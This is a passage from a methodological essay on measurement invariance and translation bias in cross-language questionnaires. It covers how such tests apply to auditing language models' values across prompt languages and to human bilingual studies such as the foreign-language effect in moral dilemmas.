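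To compare groups, researchers have to treat some items, called anchor items, as fair and test every other item against them. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, points out that comparing averages requires at least one anchor, and that the choice of anchor matters most in short questionnaires, where each item has a large effect on the score.

It is better to choose anchors before looking at the data, for example by selecting items that two translators rendered alike and that bilingual readers judged equivalent. This makes it more reasonable to assume that the anchors are equivalent across languages, but does not prove it. If the readers all missed the same connotation, the error will spread from the anchor to every item tested against it.

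### Anchoring vignettes

In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed another way to fix the scale. Respondents rate themselves and a few fictional people. Everyone reads the same descriptions of these people, so any difference in how two groups rate them should come from how the groups use the scale. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* explains that this is necessary because people tend to judge themselves by the standards of their own cultural group.

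Suppose Anna works only when she needs money, while Ben would keep working after winning the lottery because he thinks everyone should contribute. Respondents rate how strongly Anna, Ben and they themselves feel a duty to work, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Person | Rating in English | Rating in German |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 |
| Respondent | 4 | 3 |

The German respondent's own rating is a point lower, but so are their ratings of Anna and Ben. Both respondents place themselves between the two characters, so the difference between the languages disappears if we record that position instead of the number.

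The method assumes that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the characters, and that both groups understand the characters in the same way. A translated vignette can violate the second assumption, just as a translated item can. If Ben refuses to claim unemployment benefit, readers in a country without such benefits may not see what this implies about him. Vignettes therefore reduce the dependence on anchor items, but they add new texts that also have to be equivalent. For a language model, the first assumption is also uncertain, since a model may readily rate Anna and Ben but answer cautiously when asked about its own view.

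### Construct, method and item bias

The tests described so far detect patterns in the answers. To think about the causes of these patterns, cross-cultural psychologists use a classification that van de Vijver (2011) sets out in detail in *Capturing Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*.

Construct bias occurs when a construct differs between cultures. Filial piety, the quality of being a good son or daughter, is a broader idea in China than in the West, because the Chinese idea includes the expectation that children will look after their elderly parents. A questionnaire based on the Western idea would leave this out, however well it was translated. An invariance test may not reveal the gap, because it can only examine the items on the questionnaire. Researchers also need interviews or group discussions to learn what people in each culture associate with the construct.

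Method bias comes from the way a study collects its answers. The people in two samples may differ in education, for instance, or an interviewer's presence may make people more polite in one country than in another. The answer scale can also cause method bias. Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe a study in which Hispanic respondents chose the ends of a five-point scale more often than White Americans did, but not the ends of a ten-point scale. A badly translated answer option also counts as method bias, and a test of invariance can fail to detect it, as it can with other faults that affect all the items.

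Item bias, also called differential item functioning, affects a single item. The statistical tests are better at finding it than other kinds of bias. Its possible causes include a poor translation, an ambiguity in the original, content that is unfamiliar in one culture, and connotations that the words have in only one of the languages.

### Why a flagged item may be well translated

Van de Vijver and Tanzer imagine a geography test that asks for the capital of Poland. Pupils in central Europe will do better on this item than equally knowledgeable pupils in Australia because they live nearer to Poland. A statistical test would flag the item even though the translation contains no mistake. They add that bias is a property of a comparison, not of an instrument, so the same item might work well in a comparison of Germans and Danes.

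Differences of this kind also occur without translation. Zheng examined four child-rearing questions that American researchers use to measure authoritarianism, such as whether it is more important for a child to be independent or to respect elders. Black Americans score higher on these questions than White Americans, although they express more egalitarian views on policy. Zheng found that the items functioned differently in the two groups. Respect for elders may express a norm between generations instead of a preference for hierarchy, and obedience may seem prudent to parents whose children face more danger. When Zheng allowed for these differences, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

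The Slovenian item and the child-rearing items therefore differ between groups for different reasons, but in the factor model both can appear as a difference in intercept or threshold. If the German item about work has an intercept 0.8 points below the English one, the translator may have chosen too stern a word. Or the translation may be as good as German allows, and readers in Germany may associate a duty towards society with something that British readers don't think of, such as compulsory service. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the 0.8-point difference but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

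Some items could be described as either translation problems or cultural differences. The Spanish word for loyalty, for example, hints at sexual faithfulness. We could call choosing it a translator's mistake, since another word might have avoided the association, or we could see a difference in what loyalty means to Spanish speakers. Which description is better depends on whether Spanish has a word that would have worked, and only someone who knows the language can answer that.

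To find out why an item was flagged, researchers have to examine its wording. They can commission a new translation and see whether the intercept changes, ask bilingual readers, or conduct cognitive interviews. If the item is mistranslated, they should correct it and ask again, because the old answers were to a different question. If it is well translated but has a different meaning in the culture, correcting it would be a mistake. They can free its intercept, adapt the item or leave it out of the comparison, but the difference in meaning may itself be a finding.

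The same ambiguity arises when the respondent is a language model. A model might answer that item differently in German because it has learned from German texts what German speakers associate with a duty towards society. A test could then flag the item because of the model's good grasp of German.

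## What invariance tests can show about language models

A test of measurement invariance needs many respondents, so it isn't obvious how to run one on a single language model. Suppose a researcher finds a way, gives the model a work ethic questionnaire in English and in German, and the test fails. Many survey methodologists would say that the two scores cannot be compared, but that conclusion is controversial even when the respondents are people.

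### From a failed test to incomparable scores

The usual argument has four steps:

1. According to the test, the items relate to the construct differently in the two groups.
2. So people in the two groups understand or use the items differently.
3. So part of the difference between the groups' scores may come from the items and not from the construct.
4. So the scores cannot be compared.

*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) found that psychologists rarely run these tests and that violations are frequent. It concludes that reported differences between groups may not come solely from differences in the constructs being measured. This careful claim stops short of the fourth step. A single faulty item that lowers a scale mean by 0.2 points could explain most of a gap of 0.3 points but very little of a gap of 2 points.

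A failed invariance test is also weak evidence that people understand the items differently. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) points out that the standard test gives no information about why invariance fails. A different understanding of the items is one of several possible reasons.

### Closed scales and distant averages

A test can also fail for an arithmetic reason. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that this will happen whenever two groups' averages are far apart on a scale with a fixed top and bottom. Suppose three items work identically in groups A and B, and people in B are on average 1.5 units higher on the construct. Each unit should raise every answer by one point, but the scale stops at 5. If we ignore the spread within each group, the averages are as follows.

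| Item | Group A | Group B without a ceiling | Group B on a five-point scale | Rise from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

An ordinary factor model does not account for the ceiling, so item 3 will appear half a point too hard in group B, as if its translation were worded too strongly. The item's loading will also look too low in B, because people with quite different levels of the construct all choose 5.

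Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered answers already exist. In such a model, an answer of 5 means only that the person's leaning lies above the last threshold, so the ceiling on item 3 is expected and need not count as a fault. This is a good reply to the example above, but it works only if the answers vary. If everybody in group B chose 5 on every item, we would know that the group lies above the last thresholds but not how far.

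Language models can easily give answers from which no factor model can estimate a loading. The models in Helwe's study chose "strongly disagree" for every statement when they answered in Thai, and five of Meyer's 56 models gave the same number for every personality item.

Models that play personas seem to have the opposite tendency. *Plausible but Not Valid* had 37 models answer as real Lithuanian employees, using prompts that described each employee's age, job and other details. The prompts also told the models to use the full range of the scale, but the share of answers at its ends was on average 22 percentage points lower than among the employees themselves, and the share at the midpoint was 17 points higher. Answers bunched in the middle, like answers at a ceiling, leave little variation for the test to use. Researchers should therefore check the distribution of answers to each item before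 they interpret a failed test.

### Can links with other variables replace the test?

Welzel and colleagues also argue that a failed test often has no practical consequences. Their main example is an index of emancipative values, which broadly measures how much people value freedom of choice and equal opportunities. They see no reason to distrust the index just because its items fit together differently in different countries, as long as it is related to other variables as theory predicts. Welzel calls the underlying idea "compositional substitutability" in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. It means that very different mixtures of answers are interchangeable if they produce similar totals and those totals have the same consequences.

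Whether this is right depends on what a score represents. The factor model treats the answers as effects of a construct, so people with a strong work ethic should tend to agree with all the work items. Other scores are totals. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the example of alcohol consumption, which researchers can add up from beer, wine and spirits even if people who drink more beer don't drink more wine. Welzel and colleagues regard values indices as totals of this kind. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical justification for this view and ignores its drawbacks when researchers need to validate an instrument.

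This is a serious drawback for translated questionnaires. If the items don't have to correlate with each other, a mistranslated item no longer stands out, and researchers need another way to establish that each translation is correct.

Meuleman and colleagues have a further objection, which I think is the most serious for anyone who wants to drop the test.

Comparing how a score relates to other variables in different countries requires the score to measure the same thing in each country. If the German items measure something other than work ethic, the German results show how that other thing relates to voting.

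Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* that multi-group factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but they add that results can fit a theory and still be biased. In the 2001 Vietnamese survey, for example, Inglehart and Welzel's explanation for the approval of military rule fitted the country's history, but a translation error was the more likely cause.

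Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answer both replies in *Against the Mainstream*. They say they have shown the effect of closed scales by mathematical proof and with survey data. They conclude that a failed test is inconclusive when group averages differ widely, and they challenge the "unquestioned authority" of such tests. This position is compatible with using the test as one piece of evidence, which is close to what Fischer and colleagues recommend.

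### Useful evidence, but not a gatekeeper

Several other researchers have since criticised the rule that scores may be compared only after a successful test. Bratt quotes Robitzsch and Lüdtke, who wrote in 2023 that testing should not replace the "difficult non-statistical task" of showing that measurements are equivalent. They still consider the tests helpful for understanding data quality. Funder and Gardiner complained in 2024 about the "prohibitionist tone" of the debate. They fear that the rule disadvantages researchers who collect data in several countries compared with those who collect it only on their own campus.

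*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) describes a continuing tension between supporters of invariance tests and practitioners frustrated by their strict standards. It traces those standards to worries about fairness in selecting individuals, where a biased item can lead to someone being unfairly rejected. According to the paper, the assumptions behind the standards are usually irrelevant to comparisons between societies.

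Bratt examined how much a failed test matters in practice, using answers to questions about trust from 546,954 people in 39 European countries. The data failed the usual cut-offs for equal intercepts. Bratt then compared simple country averages with scores from the alignment method, which allows for items that work differently across countries. In every round of the survey, the two sets of country scores correlated at 0.994 or more for trust in other people and 0.983 or more for trust in political institutions. But the simple averages made the results look more precise than they were.

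These correlations are reassuring for a ranking of many countries, but less so for an audit of a language model, which may compare only two scores. Bratt points out that a correlation of 0.98 across countries can coexist with a large discrepancy for one or two of them.

Data can also pass an invariance test without being comparable. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round of the European Social Survey replaced interviews with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. People tend to give more socially desirable answers to an interviewer, so the countries' trust scores were probably not comparable in that round. Bratt used this case to check whether a test would detect the problem, and concluded that measurement invariance does not guarantee equivalence.

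For language models, links with other variables are an especially risky substitute for the invariance test. A model is trained on a great deal of text about which attitudes are supposed to go together, and it may reproduce those links whether or not they exist. *Plausible but Not Valid* checked seven indirect effects, in which one variable influences another through a third, that were statistically indistinguishable from zero among the real employees. Four of the seven were significant in the models' pooled answers. If a model's German work ethic score predicts its other German answers, that may therefore show only that the model has learned which answers are supposed to go together.

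### One model is one respondent

Researchers estimate a loading from how answers to different items vary together across respondents. A single model counts as one respondent, so a four-item test gives only four averages in English and four in German. Researchers can use these to check whether the answers to one item differ more between languages than the answers to the others, as in a matched-item comparison, but not whether the item's loading changed. Asking each question a thousand times makes the averages more precise but doesn't add respondents.

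*Person Comparison Invariance* (2026) notes that invariance research has focused on comparing groups, typically by their averages. An audit of one model instead compares two scores from the same respondent. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether GPT-4 is an individual whose answers vary a little, or a population, with each reply coming from one member. Earlier studies had treated models in both ways.

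Researchers who want to run a test need something to stand in for the population, and their choice changes what the construct means.

| Respondents | Why their answers differ | What the construct describes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one model | Random choice of words | Little or nothing |
| Different prompt wordings | Sensitivity to wording | How far the wording moves the model |
| Personas played by one model | Descriptions in the prompt | Which values the model attributes to which people |
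| Different models | Differences in training | How models differ from one another |

Repeated samples are the easiest to collect and the least useful. If a researcher puts each item in a separate request with a fixed prompt, the items are sampled independently, so their answers are uncorrelated across repeats except by chance. A factor model then has no shared variation to explain, even if the language model has a perfectly consistent stance on work.

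If all the items share one conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt for later ones, which can make the answers correlate. The loadings then partly measure how strongly earlier answers influence later ones. The answers may also show hardly any variation to analyse. Sühr and colleagues found that, without personas, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even when they raised the setting that controls randomness.

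Changing the wording of the prompt produces more variation in the answers. But if the phrase "be honest" raises the answers to all the work items, the resulting factor reflects the effect of that phrase. A test across languages could show whether such phrases have the same effect in German as in English, which is useful to know, but it would not show the model's stance.

When prompts assign personas, the items correlate because the model gives some personas a stronger work ethic than others. A successful test would suggest that the model expresses this work ethic through the items in the same way in both languages. Researchers who simulate surveys need to know this, but it tells us little about how the model answers without a persona.

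A population of different models comes closest to what an auditor wants, because researchers can estimate the loadings and intercepts from many models and then place any one model on the same scale in English and in German. But several versions from one company may share much of their training, so eighty models provide less information than eighty unrelated respondents would. In Meyer's personality study, response bias accounted for most of the variation between models, so models may differ mainly in their answering habits. If developers have trained all their models towards the same answer, as they may have done on sex discrimination, there is no variation to analyse.

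### When the factor model does not fit

Researchers need a factor model that fits each group reasonably well before they can test whether loadings are equal in two groups. Sühr and colleagues did not reach that test. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play 100 personas, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga every day. Each persona completed a 60-item questionnaire designed to measure five personality traits.

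An acceptable fit required a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95. GPT-4 reached 0.53 when each item had its own conversation and 0.58 when all the items shared one, and the other two language models did worse. Because the statistical model did not fit any group acceptably, the researchers could not test whether its parameters were equal across groups.

Human answers to a similar questionnaire did not fit the simple five-trait model well either, with a CFI of 0.71. The questionnaire's developers had obtained an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit for people by adding narrower traits and a general tendency to agree, but that version did not produce a solution for the language models' answers. This may be partly because the personas included details, such as a taste for yoga, that have little to do with traits such as assertiveness.

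The common shortcut of checking only Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how consistently a set of items measures one thing, would have missed the problem. Alpha averaged at least 0.90 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people, but Sühr and colleagues warn that such figures mean little when the underlying factor model does not fit.

Newer models do better, but their results depend on the questionnaire. *Plausible but Not Valid* compared the loadings from each model's simulated employees with those from real employees, and shuffled the item labels to see how much similarity would arise by chance. On a questionnaire about work performance, the similarity was greater than chance for all 30 models with a usable solution. On one about attitudes to change, this was true of only 16 of 37. The models also tended to merge aspects of a construct that people distinguish. By a standard criterion, 67% of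 the pairs of subscales in the models' answers were too similar to count as distinct, compared with 33% in the employees' answers.

### Simulated men and women

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, ran full invariance tests on a language model's answers. In each of four studies, GPT-4o-mini answered as about 300 simulated British people, and the prompt gave each person's age, gender and usually ethnicity. The researchers tested whether the items worked the same way for simulated men and women. They counted a fall in the CFI of more than 0.010 as a failure.

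| Questionnaire | CFI without constraints | Fall with equal loadings | Further fall with equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change | 0.827 | 0.01 | about 0.18 |
| Confidence with digital technology | 0.954 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | 0.993 | None | 0.001 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.972 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The paper's abstract reports full invariance across gender, but only the two questionnaires about AI showed it. The climate questionnaire clearly failed when the intercepts had to be equal, and the technology questionnaire also exceeded the limit.

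The two successes are also less impressive than they look. Cipriani and colleagues developed both AI questionnaires from GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, so they had selected items that suited the model. And the prompts for men and women may have differed too little to matter. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, changing a persona's gender moved the answers by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.49 for changing whether the persona was a manager. If the word "woman" barely affects a model's answers, the items will almost automatically work the same way for both genders. Changing the language alters every word of the prompt, so it is a much harder test.

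Cipriani and colleagues also compared the simulated people with real ones. Both AI questionnaires passed or nearly passed the test for equal intercepts, but the spread of scores differed significantly on every scale. The researchers concede that treating repeated draws from one model as separate people may be a category error. The model's parameters are fixed, and some of the apparent variation between individuals is only randomness in its output.

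### A drift between Lithuanian and English

*Plausible but Not Valid* compared languages directly by having models answer as the same 30 employees in Lithuanian and in English, with the persona, items and answer labels all translated. The average absolute difference in an item's mean was 0.26 scale points between the languages but only 0.05 between two runs in the same language, so chance is a poor explanation for most of the drift. The drift between languages ranged from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok 4.1.

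This is a language effect, but the average doesn't show its cause. Suppose every item on a scale is 0.26 points higher in Lithuanian. The scale would pass an invariance test, as it would with any shift shared by all the items. Now suppose half the items are 0.26 points higher and the other half 0.26 points lower. The scale mean would not change, but the test would show that the items work differently in the two languages. Both cases give an average drift of 0.26 because the calculation ignores plus and minus signs.

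The correlation of 0.889 between the answers in the two languages can't distinguish the two cases either, because adding the same amount to every Lithuanian answer would leave it unchanged. Researchers would have to report the direction of each item's shift and fit a factor model in both languages. The paper attempted a factor-based invariance check as part of its comparison with human answers, but dropped it because the models for the shorter scales did not converge reliably with so few respondents.

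### Eighty models as the population

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, used roughly 80 models as their respondents. They studied knowledge, not values, and asked whether models know more about a culture when they are questioned in its own language. Their method is an item response model, which estimates how difficult each question is and how able each respondent is:

*P*(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))].

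Here *b* is the difficulty of the question, and θ (theta) is a model's ability on one set of questions in one language. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For a values questionnaire, *b* could be how hard it is to agree with an item, and θ the strength of the value.

The researchers assume that a question is equally difficult in every language, so *b* has no subscript for language. Any difference between a model's English and Chinese answers must then appear as a difference in ability. In factor-model terms, they assume equal intercepts without testing for them. They also assume that all questions distinguish equally well between strong and weak models, which corresponds to equal loadings.

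Zhang and colleagues used two sets of questions to allow for models' greater fluency in English. On questions unrelated to any culture, ability was lower in the local language than in English by an average of 0.79, which means the odds of a correct answer were less than half as high. On questions about the local culture, the results were mixed. The researchers subtracted the first gap from the second and interpreted a positive difference as better access to cultural knowledge through the local language. For Chinese, the average gaps were −0.44 and +0.48, a difference of 0.92. The difference was positive in 98% of model-language combinations.

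The subtraction would remove a translation problem that affected both sets of questions in the same way. But the translators worked in opposite directions. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, while the cultural questions were translated from the local language into English. Suppose translation lowers measured ability by *c*, English fluency is worth *P*, and the true advantage of the local language is *K*. Then

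gap on general questions = −*P* − *c*

gap on cultural questions = −*P* + *K* + *c*

remainder = *K* + 2*c*.

The translation loss counts twice, both times in the local language's favor. With *K* = 0 and *c* = 0.2, the method would give an advantage of 0.4 where none exists.

The finding may well hold despite this objection. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the languages by how much training text they have, the average remainder was between 0.68 and 0.95. Translation alone could produce that only if *c* were between about 0.34 and 0.48, so that translating a question lowered the odds of a correct answer by roughly 30% to 40%. That is a large drop for cultural questions whose translations native speakers had checked. Still, the estimated size of the advantage depends on an assumption that the researchers could partly test, for example by letting the difficulty of individual questions vary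 between languages.

### What a full test across languages would need

None of these four studies tested the same instrument for full measurement invariance across prompt languages. Sühr's and Cipriani's teams worked in English, *Plausible but Not Valid* measured a drift but did not fit a factor model in both languages, and Zhang's team assumed invariance.

The methods for a full test exist. A study of models' own stances should use many different models as respondents, while a study of simulated surveys should use many personas. Cipriani and colleagues cite a guideline of about 300 respondents for a reliable exploratory factor analysis, but the largest study of models' own stances included only about 80 models.

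The usual multi-group analysis assumes that each group consists of different respondents, but here the same models or personas would answer in both languages. Researchers would therefore need the repeated-measures version of the analysis, which gives each respondent separate construct levels in English and German and allows the errors on the two versions of an item to be correlated.

Each construct needs several items, some worded in the opposite direction, and each item should go in a separate request. Items should also have more than two answer options. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) reports that equal loadings and intercepts are enough to compare construct averages when items have several ordered options, but not when they have only two. A questionnaire that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" would therefore need a stricter test.

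It would also help to plant a fault, such as changing "should" to "must" in one German item, and check whether the analysis detects it. If it doesn't, a finding of invariance may only mean that there were too few respondents or too little variation to reveal a problem.

Finally, researchers could analyse people's answers to the same two versions. If the German duty item works differently for the models but not for people in Germany and Britain, the translation is unlikely to be the cause, and researchers could next examine how the models process the German sentence. If the item works differently for both models and people, the cause may be its wording or a difference in what duty means to German and British readers.

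## Bilingual people who answer in both languages

When bilingual people answer the same questions in both languages, only the language changes, whereas comparing people in Germany with people in Britain also changes the respondents. Bilingual people are therefore the closest human counterpart to a model that answers first in English and then in German. If their answers also shift between languages, a shift in a model's answers is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

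### Two designs

In one design, researchers randomly assign bilingual people to one language version of a questionnaire. With enough people, the two groups will have similar ages, schooling and opinions on average, so a difference in their answers should come from the version they read. Ordinary surveys lack this safeguard because respondents usually choose their language. Latinos who choose Spanish in an American survey may have arrived more recently than those who choose English, and the two groups might answer differently whatever language they used.

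In the other design, each person answers both versions, ideally some time apart and with half the people starting in each language. Differences between people then don't affect the comparison. But respondents may remember their first answers and try to be consistent. A language model that gets each version in a new conversation can't remember its earlier answers, so the design suits models better than people.

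Neither design removes translation problems. Everyone assigned to Spanish reads the same Spanish text, so if one of its words is too strong, a large randomised experiment will measure the effect of that word very precisely but won't remove it.

Survey researchers use the same designs to look for bad translations. If bilinguals accept an item in English and reject it in Spanish, the translation is suspect, because the same people should have the same opinion. This assumes that language doesn't affect opinions, and many psychologists use bilinguals to test that assumption. One researcher may therefore report a gap as a translation fault where another would report the same gap as a psychological effect.

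Bilinguals can also make too much allowance for a poor translation. Someone who knows English may recognise "meet socially" behind clumsy German wording and answer the intended question, while someone who speaks only German thinks of receptions and balls.

### Cultural frame switching

People who have absorbed two cultures may interpret the world through either one, depending on the cues around them. Psychologists call this cultural frame switching. In well-known experiments published in 2000, Ying-yi Hong and colleagues used pictures, such as a national flag, as cues. Using pictures lets everyone answer the same questionnaire in the same language. If a flag can act as a cue, a language might too.

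In a 2006 study, Nairán Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues tested this idea with personality questionnaires. According to Scientific American, 225 Spanish–English bilinguals in the United States and Mexico answered in both languages and scored as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English. People who speak only English also tend to score higher on these traits than people who speak only Spanish, as reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The bilinguals' scores had shifted towards those of the group whose language they were using, though Ramírez-Esparza called the changes modest.

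The match with monolinguals is weaker evidence for the cultural explanation than it seems, because a Spanish questionnaire that understated conscientiousness would lower the scores of bilinguals and monolinguals alike. That explanation therefore depends on the researchers' separate analysis, which found that the translation did not cause the effects.

### What people learned in each language

Opinions also differ with the language of an interview. In 2014, the political scientists Taeku Lee and Efrén Pérez compared English and Spanish interviews in two large surveys of Latinos, from 1989–90 and 2006. According to their results, quoted in Pacific Standard's *Where Do Latinos Stand on Major Political Issues?*, people who answered in English were more patriotic towards the United States, while those who answered in Spanish trusted officials more and wanted a more active government. The gaps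 remained after Lee and Pérez controlled for education, national origin, citizenship and generation. Lee's earlier paper, *Language-of-Interview Effects and Latino Mass Opinion* (2001), found that neither the make-up of the samples, nor measurement error, nor a wish to give acceptable answers fully explained such gaps, though each could still explain part of them.

The gaps also extended to political facts, and cultural norms can't easily explain those gaps. A simpler explanation is that people recall things more readily when they use the language they learned them in.

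In *Unexpected, but consistent and pre-registered*, Pérez, Lee and colleagues (2023) chose a subject on which the two explanations make opposite predictions. They randomly assigned 1,645 Latino adults, who described themselves as very or completely fluent in English and Spanish, to an interview in one of the two languages. The participants rated four measures against COVID-19, such as a mask mandate, before and after reading a message that appealed to either personal or collective benefit. Support should be higher in Spanish if the language activates the norms of a culture that puts the community first, but lower if it activates what people have learned in Spanish, because Spanish-language media in the United States carried less information about the pandemic and more disinformation.

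The researchers expected support to be higher in Spanish, but it was five to six percentage points lower, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, whichever message people read. Pérez and colleagues warn that this doesn't refute the cultural explanation in general. It does show that guessing the direction of a language effect from a stereotype about the culture is risky. The result also depends on the Spanish and English questions being equivalent, which random assignment can't guarantee.

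### Grammar, or one difficult word?

A third possibility is that grammar directs people's attention. In *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality*, Pérez and Tavits expected bilinguals to express more egalitarian views in Estonian than in Russian, because Russian nouns have genders and Estonian nouns don't. They randomly assigned 1,200 people to one of the two languages, and the results supported the prediction. In a review of their later book, *Voicing Politics*, Gross (2023) describes the differences as small. For instance, people who answered in Russian were slightly more likely to accept that women are more emotional and men more rational. The results mostly held up in a second experiment with 262 people.

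Anderson (2025), in a critique that shares the title of Pérez and Tavits's book *Voicing Politics*, accepts that changing the language changed the answers but rejects grammar as the reason. The clearest objection concerns another result, that bilinguals were more aware of the "most nationalist" party in Estonia when they answered in Russian. Pérez and Tavits attributed this to Russian's position as a minority language. Anderson replies that every Russian translation of "nationalist" signals "anti-Russian". If so, the people who answered in Russian were asked a different question, and the result is a translation artefact even though it came from a randomised experiment with bilinguals.

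Anderson concludes that surveys can't reliably measure attitudes at all, because respondents always supply context that the researcher doesn't control. The example doesn't support a conclusion that broad, since a researcher who knows about the problem could describe the party's policies instead of calling it nationalist.

### The foreign-language effect

Many bilinguals learned one of their languages as a foreign language, and using a foreign language may change their answers regardless of the culture it belongs to. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, tested this with the footbridge dilemma. Five people will die under an oncoming train unless someone shoves a heavy man from a footbridge into its path, which would stop the train but kill him. The researchers asked 725 people whether they would push him. Some were native English speakers who had learned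 Spanish, and the rest were native Spanish speakers who had learned English. The table shows how many would push.

| Native language | Answering in English | Answering in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18% | 40% |
| Spanish | 47% | 19% |

If Spanish activated the norms of a more collectivist culture, both groups should have been readier to sacrifice one man for five when they answered in Spanish. A mistranslation in the Spanish text would also have pushed both groups in the same direction. But using Spanish instead of English raised the share by 22 points in one group and lowered it by 28 in the other. We can separate the two influences with a little arithmetic:

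effect of Spanish itself = (22 − 28) / 2 = −3 points

effect of using a foreign language = (22 + 28) / 2 = 25 points.

The first figure, which includes both culture and translation, is close to zero. This is stronger evidence against a translation artefact than any earlier study offers. However, all the students in a classroom used the same language, so some of the difference may be between classrooms. In a first experiment, Costa and colleagues had assigned 317 people to a language individually, and the effect was smaller. Of those using their native language, 20% would push the man, compared with 33% of those using a foreign one.

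In a milder version of the dilemma, people can save the five by switching the train to a track where it will kill one man. In the larger study, 81% would do so in their native language and 80% in a foreign one. If people who struggled with the foreign language had answered at random, the second figure would have been closer to 50%, so poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation.

Later research found the same pattern but a smaller effect. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* reports that 9.7% of Chinese speakers endorsed pushing the man when they read the dilemma in Chinese and 22.2% when they read it in English. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples totaling 9,672 people. The effect averaged 0.23 standard deviations across all dilemmas and 0.32 for those like the footbridge, where the harm is personal.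 They found no reliable effect for impersonal dilemmas overall, although one appeared when people answered on a scale with several points instead of choosing between two options. *Beyond Trolleyology* cites another meta-analysis in which the effect for personal dilemmas fell below the usual benchmark for a small effect.

Costa and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional distance, since a foreign language tends to provoke weaker emotions. Białek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025), in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, describe a mechanism that would also explain why the milder dilemma is unaffected. Suppose that, in the footbridge dilemma, the aversion to causing harm has a strength of 10 and the wish to save lives a strength of 8. If a foreign language weakens both by a quarter, they fall to 7.5 and 6, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.5, so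 more people will push the man. In the milder dilemma, both start at 8 and fall to 6, so they stay balanced.

In one experiment, 103 Tanzanians judged a man who sacrifices one person to save five, either in Chagga, their native language, or in Swahili. The participants rated him 1.15 points more moral in Swahili on a ten-point scale. The experiment can't rule out a translation problem as the cause, because nobody independently checked the translations and there was no group of native Swahili speakers for comparison.

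Proficiency seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, found that the effect in personal dilemmas was consistent among people with intermediate skills in the foreign language but not among highly proficient ones. However, *The Effect of Language Context on Bilinguals' Moral Judgments* (Peressotti, 2026) reports similar effects in people who learned a foreign language at school and in speakers of regional languages, although the two groups differ in proficiency.

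### How far a model resembles a bilingual person

A single multilingual model, like a bilingual person, has learned different things from different languages. The explanation from memory is therefore the easiest to apply to models. If the Spanish texts in a model's training data discuss vaccines less often or more sceptically than the English ones, its Spanish answers may differ from its English answers even when the translation is perfect.

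Frame switching is a stronger claim, because it predicts that the answers will move towards those of the people who speak the language. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found such a shift in a GPT model, whose answers emphasised context and relationships between people more in Chinese than in English. They replicated the result with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute the finding.

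*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports less consistent results from GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, each run 100 times in each language. When the models explained why a colleague was always late, they put slightly more weight on collective causes in Chinese, as East Asian respondents tend to do. But they mentioned more objects when describing a picture in English, the reverse of the human pattern. They also rated both excitement and calm as more desirable in English, whereas Americans tend to value excitement more and Chinese people tend to value calm more. ERNIE gave calm the highest possible rating in all 100 English runs, which looks more like an answering habit than a cultural preference.

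One of these tasks allows a comparison like the one between native speakers of English and Spanish. The models had to pick the two words that belong together from sets such as "seagull, sky, dog". East Asians more often pair related things, such as the seagull and the sky, while Americans more often pair members of a category, such as the two animals. A higher score means more pairs like the seagull and the sky. The GPT-4o figures are calculated from the averages that Hu and colleagues report.

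| Model | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |

Averaged over both models, the language made almost no difference (7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English), but each model chose more related pairs in what was presumably its weaker language. Frame switching would have raised both models' scores in Chinese, and so would a Chinese translation that favoured related pairs. Two models and one task are too little evidence to establish a foreign-language effect in models, and emotional distance is very unlikely to be its cause. Auditors could still use the same check for values, by testing whether changing the language shifts the answers of models with different dominant languages in the same direction.

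A larger study, *One Model, Many Morals*, also found little sign of frame switching. The moral judgments of the 13 models it tested differed considerably between languages, but the links between languages and moral values in the models' reasoning matched those in the corresponding human communities only sparsely and inconsistently.

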